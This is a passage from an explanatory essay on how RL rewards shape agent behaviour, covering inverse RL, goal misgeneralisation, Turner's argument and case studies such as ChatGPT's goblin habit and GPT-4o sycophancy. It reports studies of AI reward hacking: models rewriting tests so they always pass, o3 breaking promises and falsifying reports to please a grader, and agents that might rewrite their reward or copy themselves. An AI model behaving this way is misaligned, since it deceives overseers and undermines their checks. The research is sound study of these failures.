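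Most readers of these papers could not have done the calculations, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step length and the conditions that end a run. Without the length of a time step, for example, a reader can't tell whether a penalty of 0.01 per step amounts to 0.1 per second, as it would if the car made 10 decisions a second, or 0.5 per second, as it would if the car made 50.

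A reader can spot some faults in a reward function without calculation, by reading it with a specific situation in mind. At least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

### Working backwards from behaviour

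A reward function reveals little about how an agent will behave, but it may be possible to infer the reward an agent is maximising by watching what it does. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they also use it to infer what people want from their actions.

A given behaviour usually fits many reward functions. If the delivery robot takes the safe route on every trip, the step cost could be anything from 0 to 1/60, and the fall penalty could be 1 or 1,000. The reward could even be zero for everything, since every policy is then equally good. We know only that the reward lies in the cone where the safe route is optimal, and more observations of the same kind do not narrow it down. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that several rewards often fit the data equally well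 even when the data are unlimited.

An agent whose choices are partly random reveals more about its reward. If the robot takes the safe route 60% of the time, and we assume it follows the best policy with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the safe route must be better by 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04. That is the true action gap at a step cost of 0.01. If we wrongly assume a weight of 0.2, we get 0.08, but we still rank the routes correctly. Skalse and Abate note that misjudging this weight never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies.

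A mistake about the discount factor is much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be very far from the true one. Potential-based shaping explains why. An observer who believes that the agent uses γ = 0.98 cannot distinguish between two rewards that differ by 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because they would produce the same behaviour. But if the agent really uses 0.99, this difference is

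0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless shaping, but the last term is a real penalty for reaching s′. Φ can be as large as we like, so it could be 1,000 at some place in the building. The observer might then infer a reward that includes a penalty of 10 for every visit to that place, and no amount of data would provide evidence against it.

They prove a similar result for mistakes about the environment. Suppose an observer believes that the robot's short route ends in a fall 5% of the time. A reward of +1 for arriving by that route and −1 for falling then averages 0.90, as does a reward of 0 for arriving and +18 for falling, so the observer cannot tell the two apart. But if the true chance of a fall is 6%, the first averages 0.88 and the second 1.08. An agent trained on the second reward would take the short route, which the robot was right to avoid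 under the first.

Tiny errors in the observed behaviour can matter just as much. If we divide all the robot's rewards by 1,000 and keep the weight at 0.1, it takes the safe route 50.01% of the time, or 49.99% if we also reverse every sign. The two rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, but an observer would need tens of millions of trips to tell which reward the robot had. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of problem arises for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the two standard models of noisy choice.

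These are worst cases. A method that prefers small, simple rewards would not normally add a penalty of 10 that was not needed to fit the data. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these failures, but the true reward would still have to be among the remaining ones, and an observer may not know whether it is. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but do not establish how often inference goes badly wrong in practice.

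### Are simple rewards readable?

Using short, clear rewards does not remove the difficulty, because a short rule can still set a hard planning problem. The chess reward contains only three numbers. The Hungry Thirsty reward contains four, and trained people misjudged their consequences in a grid of 16 squares.

Still, when a reward scores only a result, it is easy to predict that a well-trained agent will achieve a lot of that result. Someone who reads the simple reward for Hungry Thirsty can expect the agent to be hungry as little as possible, wherever the food is, even without knowing what path it will take. The participants who added rewards for avoiding thirst could no longer be sure of this. In the boat race, the researchers could have predicted the high score that the agent achieved, but they wrongly expected it to come from finishing the race.

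A reader can also compare any two behaviours by calculating their returns, as Knox and colleagues did. If even one bad behaviour has a higher return than the intended one, the intended behaviour cannot be optimal. Failing to find such a behaviour proves much less, because the reader may have missed one.

Sometimes a reader can rule out bad behaviour without listing every possible policy, by working out the most an agent could earn while behaving that way. Suppose the delivery robot falls on a fraction *f* of its trips. Even if it delivered on all the others and its steps cost nothing, its expected return could be no more than

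(1 − *f*) − *f* = 1 − 2*f*.

The safe route returns 0.90, so an optimal policy must return at least that much and can fall on at most 5% of trips, whatever other routes the building contains. No such argument works for the boat, because the targets keep reappearing and the points it can earn without finishing grow with the length of the run.

The same limit applies to a trained robot if its designers know its average return. If it averages 0.80 over many trips, it must fall on at most 10% of them, however they trained it and whatever its network looks like. But this works only for falls, because the reward penalises them. The robot could knock over a vase on every trip without changing its return.

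## Why training may not produce the best behaviour under the reward

A reward affects training only when the agent does something that earns it, so the delivery robot can learn about the reward for a fall only by falling. Raising that reward from −1 to +100 would make jumping into the pit the optimal policy. But a robot that never fell during training would never receive the +100, so it would learn the same behaviour as before.

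The behaviour an agent learns therefore depends on what it tries during training. What it tries depends on its starting point, chance, and what it has learned so far, since it mostly repeats what has worked. Researchers call this path dependence.

The starting point alone can matter a great deal. Suppose the robot takes the safe route with probability *p*, and training adjusts a single number θ, with *p* = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A method that follows the slope of the expected return changes θ at a rate proportional to

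*p*(1 − *p*) × action gap.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the robot nearly always takes the same route, because it then rarely tries the other one and so has little chance to compare them. With an action gap of 0.04, a robot that starts by taking the safe route on 1 trip in 1,000 needs about 76 times as much training to reach an even split as a robot that starts by taking it on 1 trip in 10.

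The same difficulty affects language models. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and each group has eight responses, only 0.8% of groups contain a correct answer.

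*Trajectory First* (Braun, Auddy and Toussaint, 2025) describes a similar problem with robot arms. Different ways of moving an object often need quite different sequences of contact with it, and small random variations in a robot's movements rarely lead from one sequence to another. Agents may therefore settle on a single strategy even when they get extra reward for behaving differently from each other.

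### Two agents that walk into a pit

Incomplete learning and a bad reward can produce the same behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026), a paper about a teaching tool, gives a clear example. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and gets +10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight moves away. Two pits, each four moves from the start, also end the run. Every other move gives −0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The agent keeps a table of estimated action values, makes the move with the highest estimate 70% of the time, and otherwise moves at random.

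Going to the goal gives a return of 0.95⁷ × 10 minus about 0.60 in step penalties, or 6.38. Going to a pit with reward *R* gives 0.95³ × *R* minus about 0.29. The two returns are equal when *R* is 7.774.

| Reward for a pit | Return from going to a pit | Return from going to the goal | Optimal policy | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −8.86 | 6.38 | Goal | Goal |
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
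| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

At +20 the agent has learned correctly from a bad reward. At +5 the goal is still the better destination, but the pits are closer and end the run. Every training run ended in a pit, so the agent had no chance to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng admits to first mistaking this for reward hacking.

The optimal policy switches from the goal to a pit at 7.774, but the trained agent had already switched by 5. A designer who calculated the threshold correctly and chose 5 to stay safely below it would still get an agent that walks into pits.

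The remedies differ too. At +20 the designer has to change the reward, while at +5 it might be enough to make the agent explore more. With 25 squares, the designer can compute the optimal policy and find out which case applies. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so when one misbehaves it is often unclear whether the misbehaviour earns the most reward or training never found a policy that earns more.

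### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that people misunderstand what a reward does to an agent. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Turner doesn't expect very capable agents to be reward optimizers, though many people do.

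Turner starts from the premise that a reward changes the agent's network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which does not sound like something an agent would want. The premise is hard to dispute for the algorithms he has in mind. For example, the +10 in the reward function could not affect Jueng's agent, because the agent never reached the goal.

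The next premise is that training builds on whatever the network was already doing when the reward arrived. For example, suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot succeeds, its network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens a tendency to put rubbish in bins. Training would strengthen a tendency to pursue the button only if thoughts about the button were already guiding the robot's actions. Turner asks why we should expect the robot to learn to care about reward any more than about the blue walls of the room it is trained in. He is less sure of this step because he is describing a network's computations in everyday language, which may not fit them.

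Mathematicians have proved that some algorithms reach the optimal policy, but Turner argues that these proofs rely on conditions that do not hold in the real world. If they did hold, and an extremely pleasurable drug existed on the other side of the world, you would be compelled to go and take it. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents will leave many actions untried, including taking control of their own reward.

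Finally, Turner considers a robot that already cares about putting rubbish away and understands what the button does. It can foresee that pressing the button would teach it to press the button again and then put away less rubbish. It therefore has a reason not to press the button.

Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not care mainly about reward. Turner also argues that a reward function is a schedule of reinforcement, not a statement of how good each outcome is, and so advises designers to ask what kind of thinking each reward will strengthen instead of looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise.

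#### Selection

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but these agents need not pursue reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies the reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training favours pursuing the reward, the goal and red objects equally. Similarly, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but most people do not try to have as many as possible.

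This reply shows that selection alone does not produce an agent that pursues reward, but not that training favours the task instead. When an agent trains on many different tasks, reward may be one of the few things the tasks have in common. Turner raises this possibility himself, using the example of an agent that solves mazes and writes sonnets, though he thinks training would still strengthen the tendencies that each task rewards just as much. He also says he has not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Developers now routinely train such models on many tasks, and the models' pretraining data already includes text about rewards and graders.

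#### Agents that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust the agent's actions directly, without having it predict the results of different plans. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes discusses agents that do plan. These agents learn a value function, which estimates how good a situation is, and use it to choose between plans. They can therefore choose a plan that they have never tried and that no reward has reinforced.

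Training tends to turn the value function into an approximation of the reward. A planning agent therefore pursues something like the reward, at least in familiar situations. Its designers still need to worry about what would happen if it maximised that reward, and to this extent Turner's advice does not apply to planning agents.

Byrnes thinks that a planning agent may not maximise its reward, because its value function can misjudge unfamiliar plans. For example, many people avoid a highly addictive drug they have never taken, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so in effect edit their own reward function. Byrnes points out that a programmer would find this behaviour troubling in an AI. Normally the agent carries out a plan, receives the reward and corrects its value function. If the plan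 was to rewrite the reward function or copy itself to another computer, the correction comes too late.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent may learn the wrong thing even if the reward is exactly what the designers want and the agent earns as much of it as possible in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a famous example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

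This is goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. It differs from the reward hacking in the CoastRunners boat race because the reward function contains no mistake. Someone who read the reward function would expect the agent to go to the coin wherever the coin was.

In the training levels, going to the coin and running right earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one the agent learns. That depends on the network's structure, its starting weights and chance. A direction may be easier to learn than the appearance of a coin.

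Moving the coin in some training levels breaks the tie, but perhaps not by much. Suppose collecting the coin earns a reward of 1, and the designers move it in 1% of levels so that an agent running right misses it. Running right then earns 0.99 on average, and going to the coin earns 1. The optimal policy is now to go to the coin, but the other 99% of levels still give no evidence about which policy is better. An agent that has already learned to run right may keep doing so for a long time.

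### The same reward and a more capable agent

Training also depends on what the agent is capable of. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of this in four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

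Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave the wrong weight to something that mattered, for example by penalising lane changes too lightly. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time, and one measured speed only near a junction. They then kept each proxy fixed and varied the agent, mainly by making its network between 100 and 10,000 times larger.

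Under five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those cases, three in traffic and one in the pandemic, the true reward fell suddenly at a particular network size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and the proxy was average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the joining cars. That raised the average speed, because far more cars were already on the motorway, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work.

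Other ways of making agents more capable had similar effects. Giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. In Riverraid, longer training raised the true reward at first and then reduced it.

The switches in the optimal policy described earlier come from changing the reward. Here the reward stayed the same, but the agent's ability to exploit it changed. A gradual improvement in skill can have a sudden effect. Suppose an agent can reliably earn 0.5 by doing what its designers want, or earn 1 from an exploit that requires 20 correct moves in a row. If it gets each move right 90% of the time, the exploit works 12% of the time. At 96% the exploit works 44% of the time, so the intended behaviour is still better. At 97% the exploit works 54% of the time and becomes the better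 option, but tests of the agent at 96% would give no warning of this switch.

Pan and colleagues designed the proxies themselves, so how much their results prove depends on whether those proxies were reasonable. Most were positively correlated with the true reward, so absurd proxies do not explain the harm in general. The exception was the most vivid example, the motorway task, where the proxy used average speed and was negatively correlated with the true reward.

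In the insulin task, whether the agent's behaviour counts as misaligned depends on the choice of true reward. The proxy measured only the patient's health risk, but the true reward measured the cost to a patient who has to pay. Larger networks reduced the risk further by using more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved. Pan and colleagues count this as misalignment, though some patients would prefer the safer treatment.

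#### When the intended task is too hard

Later experiments with language models show that being bad at the intended task can also lead to reward hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also rewrite the tests, although nobody prompted them to. A successful rewrite earned the same reward as a correct program.

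For about the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their new tests contained checks that their own programs failed. For the next 15 steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems, usually without success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. This soon became their main strategy. The same sequence appeared with five different random seeds.

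Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because they earned so little reward from honest attempts. When they switched to easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to hacking. They then limited how many correct programs could influence training at each step, and both models returned to hacking sooner as the limit was lowered from 50 to 10. The reward for rewriting the tests was the same throughout, so the change came from how much the models could gain by solving the problems.

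This is good evidence about the cause, but only for two small models that were, unusually, allowed to edit their own tests. Other models may respond differently. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed automatic checks, reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after researchers had primed it, unlike Qwen models of a similar size. The review also notes that a model too weak to produce an exploit cannot learn to use it.

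### Random rewards

In the most extreme case, the reward contains no information about what the designers want. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, with several such rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
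| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the rewards were random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen models nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But according to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

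Shao and colleagues attribute learning from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of updates. Without clipping, the changes should cancel out on average, because a random reward is as likely to make a given response more probable as less probable.

Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which the token cannot reach because a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore stop the token from becoming less likely, but not from becoming more likely. Over many random rewards, tokens that were already likely tend to become more so. On this account, training strengthened Qwen's existing habit of working through problems in code.

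Other researchers doubt that the model got better at mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. Much of the improvement on MATH-500 also came from the model getting used to the prompt format, since training raised its score to about what it already achieved without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a model trained this way should at least beat what simple prompting achieves without training.

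The clipping explanation is also in doubt. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Another explanation is that stronger models give fewer wrong answers, so random rewards harm them less. The task also matters, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task but not on others.

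#### Different models, identical training data

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of its responses. They took two versions of the language model OLMo-2. One came from the end of its main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after it had been trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They collected each version's responses to newly generated arithmetic problems, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Then they gave the responses random rewards and trained both versions on exactly the same responses and rewards.

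| Source of the responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from both sets of responses. Their quality cannot explain this, since both versions learned from the same responses. Memorised answers cannot explain it either, though they may account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. Chance also played a large part. In the second row, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points, so the runs finished at only 18% on average.

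Starting accuracy was a poor guide to what training would achieve. Two other versions of OLMo-2 started at 3.5% accuracy. When Mao and colleagues trained them with a reward for correct answers, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

They also tried replacing the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised one version's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Their explanation is that the instruction prompts the model to do something like mathematics, and random rewards then sometimes strengthen skills it already has. This fits the results, but it can't be used to predict which models have such skills or which runs will strengthen them.

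### Beliefs about the grader

Turner predicted that agents would not care mainly about reward, but left open what would happen with language models. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, published a test of a similar question in July 2026. They call a model reward-seeking if it acts on its beliefs about what the grader of its output rewards. In one example, a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

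It is usually hard to tell whether a model wants to please its grader or its user, because both tend to want the same thing. Simply telling a model that they disagree does not settle the matter, since it may suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on made-up news articles, academic papers and company memos. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. In the documents for a second copy, the preferences were the other way round. They measured

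grader gap = how often the first copy uses a style − how often the second copy uses it,

where the style is the one that the grader prefers in the first copy's documents. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents had to describe both preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one, and models assumed that other people shared it. A model that wrote code in the grader's favourite style might therefore have been trying to please its users.

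They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The model's preferences changed much less when the documents described conflicts between these other parties, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems, but smaller and less certain on some longer tasks.

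*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it then needed to finish the task. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
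|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A late version of the model that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have looked more honest than either early version. A developer who saw only that result could easily have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to regulators.

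To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

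These results count against a simple reading of Turner's argument, in which thoughts about reward play little part in what an agent does. But they do not refute his main prediction. Højmark and colleagues did not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, and they compared the grader with only three other parties. They also studied a single training run and did not test how much of the effect would remain after safety training.

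To predict what a reward-seeking model will do, we also need to know what it believes. Both late versions in the honesty test came from the same training run and had the same reward function, but they behaved very differently because they had read different documents about what the grader rewarded.

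## What happened when rewards for language models were changed

Developers of language models often change rewards but rarely publish the details. To show that a small change to the reward caused a large change in behaviour, they would need to measure the change and train several models with each version of the reward. The two groups of models would also need to differ more from each other than the models within each group do. The two best-known cases at OpenAI fall well short of this standard, but they involve widely used products, and OpenAI investigated both in some detail.

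### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but that nobody was especially alarmed.

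The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found out where most of them came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with an instruction to be playful and undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses did.

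The instruction might explain part of this, but OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for writing in the Nerdy style. Researchers compared the scores of training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the data sets they audited, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction, yet the habit spread to other conversations. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the instruction. This could happen if training adjusted a part of the network that both kinds of answer use, though OpenAI does not propose this explanation. For example, if "goblin" appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of other answers, and the adjustment quadrupled the word's odds in both, it would then appear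 in about 4% and 0.04%.

Reusing the model's outputs as training data made the problem worse. Developers often take text that a model produced during reinforcement learning and use it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The reward had made the word "goblin" more common in the outputs, so some of the examples contained it, and a model trained on them used it more readily. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unexpected mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

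OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to talk about animals or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

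OpenAI does not say how much extra reward the creature words earned, but it may have been very little. By the earlier formula for the drift penalty, if the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, about 0.1 points of extra reward is enough to make a rare word 2.75 times as common. The penalty also measures drift only from the model that training started with. If each new model is trained on the outputs of the one before, the increases multiply, and three such rounds would make the word about 21 times as common.

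Mentions of goblins were concentrated in one personality and increased during training. Together with the audit of the scores, these patterns make a strong case that the Nerdy reward caused the habit. However, OpenAI does not report a controlled test, which would train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often each mentions goblins.

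The goblin case is limited evidence that small changes to a reward can matter greatly, because OpenAI had added a whole new reward and the known effect was on the choice of words. It is better evidence that a reward does not show what an agent will do, since nobody who read a description of the Nerdy style would have predicted that the model would talk about goblins. But once the researchers suspected a particular word, they could test whether the reward favoured it by scoring outputs they already had, without training another model.

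### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had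 weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Separate tests could miss this. Suppose the combined reward scores a frank answer 0.25 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.1. If developers test the changes one at a time, the frank answer stays ahead by 0.15 in each test. With all three changes, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.05. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals or any scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the real numbers followed this pattern.

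OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release. Its automated tests gave generally good results, and a small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

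The trial with users had a weakness as a check, because trials of this kind count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added those same ratings to the reward. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will also earn one in the trial. Xu cites a related experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback raised evaluators' ratings of a model's performance by 9.4 points while its true performance fell by 1.8.

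OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI would have to train a model with every combination of the changes to find out which one was responsible. Three changes give eight combinations, and each would need several runs to allow for chance. Without those runs, we know only that an update OpenAI expected to be "fairly subtle" had a large effect. We don't know whether the change to the reward was small, or even whether the reward was the main cause.

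### A slightly modified safety reward

Xu tried to test sensitivity directly. The experiments started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. The training prompts covered safety, human values and general requests, each with its own reward model.

Xu trained three versions of a language model. Model-1 and Model-2 used the same prompts in the same proportions and differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1 but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as either unsafe or normal. Xu reports that Model-2 and Model-3 performed very differently from Model-1 on tests of safety and human values that did not resemble the training data.

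Xu does not measure how much the safety reward model was modified, so it is unclear whether the changes were as small as they sound. If they were, the results would be striking. "Slight" might describe the number of labels changed or the effect on the scores, which can be very different. Xu could have scored the same few thousand responses with both versions and reported the average difference, the largest difference and the correlation.

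In the comparison with Model-3, the prompts that the model practised on changed, but the reward models stayed the same. Xu does not say what share of the training data the 200 prompts made up. These prompts lay on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where rewards for being helpful and for avoiding harm may conflict, so they may have taught the model more than ordinary prompts. Removing 200 prompts at random would have shown whether this explained the difference between the models.

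Chance is another possible explanation, because Xu reports no repeated runs with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge with a flaw that a model could discover during training. Five of ten runs with this judge on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. Someone who compared two of those runs would see a large difference about half the time, although the reward was identical.

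Xu says that two software frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance, which is some reassurance, but does not say which of the three models the comparison covered. Xu also mentions that random noise in training commonly makes repeated runs differ.

The settings may also have made the model unusually sensitive. Xu gave the drift penalty a weight of only 0.001. Under the bound derived earlier, ε/(2β), changing every score by up to 0.002 could move all the probability from some responses to others. This is only a rough guide, because the bound describes the best policy, and this training also rescaled the rewards within each group of responses. Still, a developer who uses a much stronger penalty would not necessarily get the same result.

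Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical testing. The experiments make it plausible that large language models are sensitive to changes in the reward. To confirm this, someone would have to repeat them with several random seeds and measure how much the reward was changed.

### A penalty of 0.0003 per token

Some developers change a reward slightly because they want a large effect. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, wanted to control how long a model reasons before it answers. They put a target length in the prompt and used the reward

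(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|,

with lengths in tokens. Before this training, users could not control the length of the model's reasoning. Afterwards, the model kept close to whatever target the prompt gave. It gave direct solutions when the target was short and checked its own work when the target was long. On mathematics tests it was also more accurate than S1, an earlier method that imposes a hard limit on tokens.

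The length penalty can outweigh correctness, although Xu describes it as a tie-breaker. An answer that misses its target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, and a correct answer that misses by about 3,333 loses everything it gained from being correct. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck chose targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. If the target is 100, a correct answer of 3,500 tokens scores −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly 100 tokens.

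Even a tiny penalty can have a strong effect with GRPO, which compares responses within a group. Suppose a group contains two correct answers, one at the target length and one 10 tokens off, with rewards of 1 and 0.997. The average is 0.9985 and the standard deviation is 0.0015, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if one answer had been correct and the other wrong. Ties in the main reward therefore affect the trained agent as well as the optimal policy. When every response in a group gets the same score for correctness, a small extra term alone determines what the model learns from that group.

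The best control would be to train the same model on the same prompts without the penalty, since S1 differs in more than its reward. Even without that control, random variation between runs would not explain why the model's reasoning gets longer or shorter as the target changes. The developers of HyperCLOVA X THINK also trained their model with this kind of penalty for about 300 steps, and for another 100 or so with a version meant to shorten the reasoning.

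In this case, a small term in the reward had a large effect. Its designers intended that effect, and anyone who read the reward could have predicted it.

### The same reward with a different prompt

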